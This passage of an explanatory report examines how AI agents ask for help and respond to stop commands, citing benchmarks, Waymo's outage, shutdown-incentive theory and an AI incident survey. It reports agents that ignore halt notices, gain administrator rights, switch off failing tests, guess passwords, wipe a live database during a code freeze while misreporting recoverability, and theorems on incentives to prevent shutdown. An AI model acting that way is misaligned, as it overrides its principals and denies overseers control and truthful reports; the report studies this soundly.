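If the new invoice comes from the same mix as the old nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places among them. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, in which case the set contains the right action. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate.

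A stricter target needs more data. With a target of 5% failures, the position would be 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine scores. The program would therefore have to keep every option and ask about every invoice. Ren and colleagues used 400 labelled examples, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to prepare. For tasks with several steps, they scored each task by the step where the model was least confident in the right action, so that the guarantee covered the whole task.

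In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which it knew only in part. It completed 74% of tasks against a target of 75%, while a robot that never asked for help completed 38%. But the arm asked for help in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, a robot with a target of 85% chose a correct plan 87% of the time and finished the task 76% of the time, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution.

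Ren and colleagues also tried the method with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E regardless of what they said. It still met the target, but only by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for their main model. A good threshold can therefore keep a poor model safe, but the model may ask for help often enough to annoy the people working with it.

The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that new cases resemble the old ones. It holds only on average, so an agent could meet its target over all invoices while handling those from one unusual supplier badly. Later research has concentrated on changing conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) introduces versions of the method for when the mix of cases changes after calibration, such as when a company takes on many foreign suppliers. In experiments,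 these versions kept to the target where the standard method did not.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) describes how calibration can become unreliable when the way a model runs changes, even if the cases stay the same. For example, someone might compress the model to save money or adjust how randomly it picks its words. In tests on eight small models, such changes altered the scores enough that the original calibration substantially overstated reliability. A company that rents its model from a developer may not hear about these changes, so it should recalibrate regularly.

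### Who stops whom in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often an agent stops to ask with how often people interrupt it, using 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, mostly software work, from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents its customers built, but couldn't group those actions into sessions.

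The agent's median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more as tasks got harder, but Claude's questions increased faster, and on complex tasks Claude stopped itself more often than people stopped it. This is some evidence that Claude can tell when it is less sure.

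Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that experienced users are still supervising.

That seems partly right. A user who approves every command can object by refusing one. When she stops approving each command, some of those refusals will become interruptions, even if she pays no more attention than before. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks. And people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it. Still, the figures show that many people who give up approving each command continue to halt the agent.

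Among the customers' agents, a person appeared to have some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, perhaps because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one at a time.

The commonest reasons for stopping were different on each side:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
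| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine of Claude's stops was a request for approval. Most of the others were ordinary consultation between colleagues. Humans most often interrupted to supply something the agent lacked. It probably should have asked in some of those cases, though an agent that has misunderstood the code may not know it needs correcting.

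The study has serious limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. It covers only one company's models, and its findings about interruptions come from one product. Claude labelled the reasons for stops and the difficulty of each task, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying sessions. When they checked the labels, Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Most importantly, Anthropic did not test whether the stops came at the right moments, and an agent could ask twice as many questions on hard tasks without asking any of the ones that mattered.

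Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit from its recommendation that regulators not require a person to approve every action. But its data offer a decent argument for narrower rules. Only 0.8% of the customers' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If that estimate is right, a rule covering only irreversible actions would require a person to approve one action in 125.

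### Tests with information missing

Researchers test whether agents ask for help at the right moments by removing information that an agent needs and seeing if it notices. Trinh and colleagues built 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information that are missing, unclear or contradictory. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the planted gaps.

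With complete information, the four models tested solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks within three attempts. When the models had to ask for missing details, the best result was 39% on database queries and 9% on programming. The table shows the share of missing details that each model never asked about and the share of its questions that weren't about any missing detail.

| Model | Queries: gaps missed | Queries: needless questions | Programming: gaps missed | Programming: needless questions |
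|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

The scoring of needless questions may be somewhat harsh, because it counts a sensible question as wasted if it is about anything other than a planted gap. Missing a planted gap is harder to excuse, because Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that nobody could fill by searching or guessing.

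These models have since been replaced, but newer ones have the same weakness. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, gave seven agents 130 tasks on a simulated phone, along with a record of its owner's past actions. If the owner says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the record but has to ask what time. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, missed 55.8% of the details it needed to ask about, and 34.2% of what it did ask was unnecessary. Gemini 3.7 Flash missed 89.4% of the details it needed to ask about.

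Claude Opus 5 performed over 91% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. For example, it might book a table but for the wrong time. When Ning and colleagues added a separate stage for asking questions, agents gathered more information and succeeded more often, but they also asked more unnecessary questions.

Newer models may ask more questions without asking better ones. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23.0% of the tasks that involved looking something up, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said.

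Ordinary success scores hide many failures to ask for help, because an agent that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that asks. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 78 successful runs on ambiguous requests, such as one that could refer to either of two items. In 69 of them, the agent picked an item while at least two were still plausible. A company that tested only results would conclude that the agent understood these requests.

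Agents also time their questions poorly, though this is less clear. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 benchmark study, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions on incomplete office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, by which time the invoice agent could have paid half the batch.

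An agent can read first and ask before it changes anything, rather than asking everything at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when Trinh and colleagues let it explore the database, but 11% when they gave it only the task descriptions. An agent can't know that "quick" needs defining, for example, until it sees that the database records only times in seconds.

### Agents that don't know they are wrong

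An agent asks only about things it is unsure of. Trinh and colleagues used another model to classify more than 3,600 failures and found that the GPT models failed mostly by acting on false beliefs. These models called the right tool with the wrong values and didn't ask for help because they did not detect a problem. Giving them a way to ask hardly changed this.

Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed the problem but continued anyway. In 45% of the failures the judge attributed to poor alignment with the task, its reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, yet it still submitted an answer. Such an agent needs a reason to act on its doubts, and giving it one is easier than getting an agent to have doubts in the first place.

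Missing rules are harder for an agent to notice than missing facts. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six in which the goal, the background or the rules were vague or absent. Five models, each in four different programs, produced 20,160 runs. The share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but by only 2 points when the rules were unclear. Unclear rules did, however, reduce compliance with the intended rules by 73 points.

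The invoice agent could do the most harm by breaking a rule that nobody told it about. It has a reason to ask which account to pay from, because it can't continue without knowing. But if nobody has told it that payments to new suppliers need a second signature, it can pay them without difficulty and has no reason to ask. Huang and colleagues estimated that most of the rule-breaking would remain even if every question the agents asked had received a complete answer. Companies therefore can't rely on agents to ask about rules, and should build the important ones into the program.

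### Agents that know they are stuck

Agents sometimes keep going even when they have enough evidence that they should stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took programming tasks that agents could solve and added obstacles, some of which only an outsider could remove. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair files that it had no permission to change. It had seen enough to know this within five steps, but it kept retrying, tried to gain administrator rights, switched off the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

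In 98.6% of runs across eight models, agents facing such obstacles collected enough evidence that they were stuck, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. Every unsafe action that Chen and colleagues detected, such as guessing passwords, came after the agent had this evidence.

Chen and colleagues tested a simple remedy. They added a tool for handing the problem to a person and told the agent to use it for obstacles it couldn't remove. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe actions after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents could already end a task by reporting that they hadn't verified the result, so the tool and its instructions seem to have helped by making it acceptable to leave the job unfinished. Workers at the water utility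 also stopped more easily when they could hand a job to someone else.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had often run to the limit, improved greatly. The smaller of two Qwen models did not use the tool in about four-fifths of runs. For that model, Chen and colleagues had the surrounding program detect a pattern of refusals and remind the agent to review what it could still do, which raised its handover rate from 16.3% to 42.5%.

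Encouraging agents to stop also made a few stop too soon. In ten runs, an agent handed over its task because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. When agents handed over, they nearly always described the obstacle, but 35.7% of their reports were incomplete about what they had already done, which is what whoever takes over a half-finished database migration most needs to know.

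### When every agent asks at once

Asking for help only works if someone is free to answer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has staff who respond to requests for help from its cars, and on an ordinary day few cars need them at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but may also ask a person to confirm that this is safe. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and their requests came in a "concentrated spike". The resulting backlog delayed answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

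Waymo's account gives the number of junctions its cars crossed but not the number of cars that got stuck. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a figure of over 1,500 stuck cars in its report of a public hearing in March 2026. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The surge in questions from the cars also slowed the hotline that firefighters and police use to reach Waymo when they urgently need a car moved.

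Each car was probably behaving sensibly by itself, but they all had the same reason to ask for help. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars asks about 40 questions an hour, and each takes a minute to answer, so one person can manage. If a power cut makes every car ask once an hour, 1,000 questions arrive and that person can answer only 60. After an hour, 940 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait nearly 16 hours. These figures are invented, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car.

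A company could hire more people, but few would employ 17 just to cover power cuts. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It decided to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Waymo is thus answering the question once for the whole fleet, which is sensible if the answer is the same at every junction.

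Companies with many software agents could have the same problem. If a bank changes the format of its statements, 500 agents may ask about it on the same morning. The program that collects their questions should group those with a common cause and keep a separate channel for people reporting harm. It also needs a default for questions that nobody gets to.

### What a question cannot replace

An agent that asks for help at the right moments would need to be halted less often, but its timing depends on the judgement of the same system that may be going wrong. Ren and colleagues accept a chosen rate of failure. A failure occurs when the robot's set of candidate actions doesn't include the right one. If the set contains only one wrong action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several wrong actions, the robot asks the person to choose among them, and the method relies on the person to halt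 the robot instead.

People also learn things that an agent has no reason to ask about. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave web agents instructions containing a mistake and had a simulated user correct it partway through. Without the correction, most models almost never did what the user wanted. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in more than half of the tasks within about 15 further actions. Because the original instruction was clear, even an agent that asked about every ambiguity would have gone ahead unless the user interrupted it.

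An agent also sends its questions to whoever its designers chose, normally the user. The accounts clerk could see the duplicates on the bank statement, but the agent would have written to the finance manager. A bystander in the kitchen with the overheating oven would not get a message. A right to halt lets these people stop the agent without waiting for it to consult them.

Some decisions are also too large for any one agent to raise. During the power cut, each car could ask about its own junction, but deciding to take the whole fleet off the road required knowing conditions across the city. Waymo paused the service after officials urged people to stay off the streets.

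Requests for help and human halts catch different mistakes, so a company gains from having both. If the invoice agent asked about 60% of its errors, roughly the best rate in Trinh and colleagues' tests, and an attentive clerk caught half of the rest, together they would catch 80%. But people may become less attentive when an agent usually asks good questions. After a month of sensible messages, the finance manager may assume that an evening without any means the payments are in order, but the agent also wouldn't send a message about a duplicate it had mistaken for a new invoice.

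## Does an agent obey when told to stop?

Suppose the finance manager spots a duplicate payment and types "stop" into the invoice agent's chat box. The program around the agent may treat the word as a command and end the run itself, whatever the model would have done next. Or it may pass the word to the model as more text, and then the payments end only if the model stops issuing payment instructions. In that case the manager has only made a request, although she thinks she has given an order, and the chat box doesn't show her the difference.

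### Two instructions that did not hold

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to alter anything without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones and to add a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

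In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. It started deleting them anyway. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she reached the computer it was running on and stopped it there. By her account, her real inbox was far larger than the one she had practised on, so the agent had to compress its record of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait.

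Both accounts come mainly from the users, and a model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence. Compression could explain why Yue's agent lost its standing instruction, but not why the new messages failed to stop it. Some programs hold a new message until the agent finishes its current turn, so the model may not receive "stop" until the work is done. Replit's remedy is sensible because an agent without access to the live database can't wipe it, even if the model has lost its instructions.

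### The off-switch game

Lost and late stop commands are engineering faults. Whether an agent has any reason to obey a stop command it receives and understands is a harder question. An agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disobey, because it can't fetch coffee after someone switches it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent would want to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot has three options:

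- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can propose the action and wait, while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

Let U be the value of the action to the person, which may be negative. Switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure of U. In the restatement by *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance picks U at the start and only the person knows the result. Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, weighted by probability, the options are worth:

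acting = E[U]

switching itself off = 0

waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

The last line assumes a rational person, who allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the invoice agent is considering a batch of payments. It believes U is +10 with probability 0.7, because the bills are probably due, and −20 with probability 0.3, because they may be duplicates.

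acting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

waiting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The agent gains 6 by leaving the manager able to stop it, because she has information it lacks. This gain depends on her decision being related to U. If she switched the agent off at random, the agent would learn nothing from her decision and would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

People make mistakes, so suppose the manager gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the payments are good or bad.

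waiting = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e

This falls below 1, the value of acting, once e exceeds 6/13, or about 46%. An agent this unsure should wait even for somebody who does only slightly better than tossing a coin. The tolerance shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more confident:

| Agent's probability that the payments are good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the manager never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
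|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain it is right has a reason to bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake, and it can be wrong. Many failures in Trinh and colleagues' tests came from agents acting confidently on false beliefs. The agent therefore sometimes has the least incentive to wait when a person most needs to step in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. They describe one case where the agent should bypass the person, though. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

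Among the manager's mistakes, only wrongful stops can make waiting worse for the agent than acting. If she approves everything, waiting is no worse, because a bad payment does the same harm with or without her approval. An agent that reasoned this way would have more reason to bypass a nervous supervisor than an inattentive one, which most companies would not want.

Designers could try to make the agent less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the agent's incentive to wait, but that an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants does less useful work. The loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from.

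The game is much simpler than a real case. It has only one decision, and waiting costs nothing, whereas a real supplier may charge for late payment. The person is also the agent's only source of information about U. If the agent could look elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, find out whether the bills were duplicates, and then decide for itself. Above all, the game assumes that the agent wants what is best for the person, which developers would most like to be able to guarantee.

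### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid being stopped. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that brought the highest rewards. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong imagined a robot that could sort boxes inside a warehouse or get a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it loses the reward. The robot may learn that going outside brings little reward, even on dry days, and it may also learn to disable its shutdown button.

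Their remedy is to keep interruptions out of what the agent learns. They treat an interruption as a temporary change of behaviour imposed on the robot. Some learning methods already cope with this. Q-learning, for instance, estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will take the best available action next, so it matters little that a person forced a different one. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent really took, so it needs to be modified first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as showing that such methods can learn the same best behaviour as if nobody had interfered, with some limits on how often people interrupt.

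This result applies to a stop that somebody enforces. The robot in the rain doesn't choose whether to comply, and the mathematics only shows how to keep it from learning the wrong lesson afterwards. Language models could still learn that lesson, because developers train agents by rewarding them for finishing long tasks. If halted tasks earn nothing, the training may teach the agent to avoid being halted.

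### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley is more pessimistic about the incentives. He wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems that suggest these requirements conflict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the first theorem, in which an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely.

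The idea is easiest to see for an agent that maximises expected value. Let R be the value it places on continuing to run and S the value it places on being shut down. If it can reduce the chance of a press from g to f, then

gain from interfering = (g − f) × (R − S).

Suppose an agent values continuing at R = 10 and being stopped at S = 0. If it can cut the chance that someone presses the stop button from 50% to 10%, interfering raises its expected value by 4, from 5 to 9. The agent has a reason to prevent a press whenever R is greater than S, and a reason to press the button itself whenever S is greater. Only an agent that values the two outcomes equally has no reason to interfere.

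Thornley's first theorem reaches this conclusion from six weaker assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the better result.
4. It doesn't mind which of two equally good results becomes more likely.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
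6. It doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about what follows.

According to Perez, the theorems together show that some qualities that make an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. One is discriminating between options, since an agent that cares how things turn out will seldom value running and stopping exactly equally. Another is patience, because a patient agent gives more weight to what it could achieve later and will give up more now to keep running.

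Thorstad accepts the first five assumptions for the sake of argument and attacks the sixth. He argues that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop, and that a request to shut down can change the agent's choice. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. A shutdown request is evidence that somebody has seen a danger, which is the reasoning behind the off-switch game, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between complying with a request and defying it.

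This is a good objection, but it leaves the difficult task of building an agent that cares about the request. Thorstad is also writing about agents about to cause an existential catastrophe, where an urgent warning should outweigh almost anything. A bare "stop the payments" message is much weaker evidence of disaster, and an agent confident in its work might discount it.

Building on Thornley's proposals, Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter games. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to extend the game. They learned to choose the game's length roughly at random, then collect nearly as many coins as that length allowed. Thorstad objects that choosing at random wastes useful work. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, such an agent would collect about 50 on average, while an ordinary agent would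 nearly always take the 100. A company might accept that loss in an agent that could do serious harm, but probably not in one that sorts invoices.

### What agents did when asked

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions have sometimes removed the resistance. Three other studies from 2026 cover what happens when someone asks an agent to stop or change course during routine work.

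In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents check a server's health by running a few harmless commands. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operator had halted the work and that it should issue no more commands. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 trials. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the output and always mentioned it when it was in the conversation, but either way they ran about two and a half more commands, roughly the rest of the job. They tended to finish the job before reporting the halt.

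On the same server, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the notice appeared in the output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. When Munirathinam instead used a login notice to ask agents not to start at all, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 11. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that obeys a notice not to start will also stop once it has begun.

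In a last experiment, six models worked on a simulated task. When the notice only asked them to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those, and none of the other five, including the much newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped more than 5 times in 20. Munirathinam then added a small program that read every tool result before the model did and ended the run when it found the notice. The program stopped all 120 runs with a notice and none of the 60 without one. This confirms that the mechanism worked with six different models, but it doesn't show whether they would choose to stop, because the program gave them no choice.

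These were small trials of one kind of notice, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. The task was also a harmless health check, so the trials can't show whether the same models would continue with a destructive one.

Agents did much better in a test that gave them a clear way to comply. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models through 67 simulated interruption scenarios, with tasks such as dispensing medication and moving warehouse stock. In each scenario, someone has explicitly told the agent to stop or pause before a queued operation, and the agent has tools to pause, cancel the queue, save its place and ask for permission to resume. For up to four turns, another model then presses the agent to continue, for example because the work is nearly finished or a deadline is close. The agent fails if it continues, even if it acknowledges the stop first.

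Each model ran every scenario twice, once told that it was trusted to work independently and once warned to stay within its authority. According to one of the four models that Jia and colleagues used as judges, agents failed 12.3% of the time on average. That average is misleading because Llama-3.3-70B failed in 91.0% of runs, while ten of the other models failed in fewer than 10%. Without Llama, the average would be about 5%. In the main judge's verdicts, interruption was also among the categories with fewer failures, but people who checked a sample of those verdicts across all categories agreed with only 78% of them.

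GPT-4o-mini failed in fewer than one run in ten in the first study, yet it ignored every halt on Munirathinam's server. The most likely explanation is that the stop was part of the task in the first study and a stray line of text in Munirathinam's. A pause tool also gives an agent something to do when it stops. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave stuck agents a tool for handing over their work.

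An agent may still give in to sustained pressure. Jia and colleagues closely examined four of the interruption failures, and in each one the agent held out for at least its first two turns. In a separate set of 180 scenarios covering every kind of risk, raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the share of unsafe runs from 43.3% to 49.4%. A manager who says "stop" once and then lets impatient colleagues argue with the agent risks having it give in to them.

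People often want to halt only part of the work. The finance manager might tell the agent to stop paying foreign suppliers but carry on with the rest, which is a change of instructions. Zou and colleagues had simulated users correct web agents partway through a task. The users also added or withdrew requirements, usually when the agent was 60% of the way through its original course. Across 165 tasks, each further message generally helped. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% after one and 42% after three. Mistral Large 3's success rate rose only from 3% to 14%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse after the third message than after the second.

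One of their examples resembles the agents that acknowledged a halt and kept working. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user supplied a new starting point. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the change, but it left the old address in the map's form and reported times for the wrong journey. The finance manager should therefore check the payment queue as well as the agent's reply.

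### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how their models should respond when told to stop. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Anthropic ranks this above the model's wider ethical judgement for the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree openly and decline work it considers wrong, but it may not use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid a shutdown.

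OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, takes a similar position. It allows models to pursue only the goals their instructions give them, and expressly excludes self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals of their own. Under the Spec, an agent working alone should also have an agreed scope with a time limit, and should make sure any sub-agents stop when the time is up. OpenAI relies more than Anthropic does on ranking whose instructions prevail, and less on explaining why a model should accept correction during this period.

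These rules are aims for training, and a model may not follow them. They also limit who can stop an agent by talking to it. Both companies tell their models to treat text in web pages, files and tool results as information, not as instructions from the user or deployer. This protects the agent from strangers, since anyone who could halt it with a line of text could sabotage its work, and Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could misuse such a notice. But a model that ignores a halt in a command's output may therefore be doing roughly what its developer intended. That justification is weaker for the halts that appeared in the conversation, which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini noticed but did not obey.

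The accounts clerk is in the same position as the server. If she emails the invoice agent to say that it is paying last week's bills, the agent should treat her message as information and may well decide that she is mistaken. The company could write in the agent's standing instructions that it must stop when anyone on the accounts team tells it to. Giving her the hold button would be safer, because it works regardless of what the model does.

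## Who has actually stopped AI systems so far?

Perez found that nothing stopped the AI system in 972 of 1,213 incidents (about 80%) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that has collected reports of harm caused by AI since 2020. In the other 241, a company, a court or a government agency usually stopped it. Built-in cut-offs stopped very few of the systems.

### How Perez counted

Perez used the May 2026 version of the catalogue, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez developed the coding rules on 80 of them, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, each model read a summary and up to eight reports, then judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental.

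| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of it starting to post racist messages. In 2021, California suspended a permit to test driverless cars, and in 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

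What counts as a stop is sometimes unclear. Perez's rules exclude a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, which Perez does not count as a stop. But Perez does count Uber's suspension of its driverless tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. In both cases a company withdrew its machines after an accident, so another researcher could reasonably get a figure somewhat different from 80%.

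### Missing authority and missing means

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but lacked a necessary element, which Perez classifies as legal in 506 incidents and technical in 126.

COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, illustrates the legal gap. American courts used its scores for years after critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias. Any judge could have ignored the score, but no institution was responsible for reviewing the program and suspending it. A 2016 crash illustrates the technical gap. A Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras couldn't distinguish from a bright sky, and no existing system would have detected the lorry in time.

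For agentic systems the proportions reverse:

| Kind of system | Legal element missing | Technical element missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces output only | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez's definition of an agentic system includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, and 23 of the 30 technical gaps involve vehicles or robots, while only six involve software agents. A car may lack a sensor that detects danger soon enough, which has little to do with paying invoices. The gaps therefore may not mean that companies using agents should worry more about stop buttons than about permissions.

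Perez also found that agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that only produce output. In the other 82 of the 120 agentic incidents, nobody stopped the system. Something needed for a stop was missing in 35 of these, and in the remaining 47 a stop was available but nobody used it. The count of 47 may be too high, because Perez's rules put many doubtful cases in that group. Even so, the finding fits what happened on the escalator at Davis station, where people walked past a working stop button.

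### How far to trust the figures

The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been possible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed the coding in five. The estimate that 80% of incidents had no stop is still fairly reliable, since the share was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

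A larger problem is that the catalogue contains only reported incidents, and people report harm more readily than harm that was avoided. If an engineer stops a faulty agent before it does damage, the case will probably never appear. The study therefore can't show how often people stop AI systems in general.

The finding about missing legal authority is the weakest. Perez's rules automatically classify deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, on the grounds that victims mainly lack someone with a duty to take it down. That is reasonable, but platforms also can't reliably screen out such content before it appears, which is a technical gap. To test the rule, Perez reversed its decision in the 78 cases where it had settled a disagreement between the models, and the legal share fell from 80% to no lower than 68%.

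This test is too lenient, because the models also applied the rule themselves. Both models cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share would be 257 out of 632, or 41%, and the main finding would reverse. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how one classifies this content. The rule can't explain the figures for agentic systems, because it only adds legal cases, and agentic systems have just five of those.

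### Hugging Face stops an unknown agent

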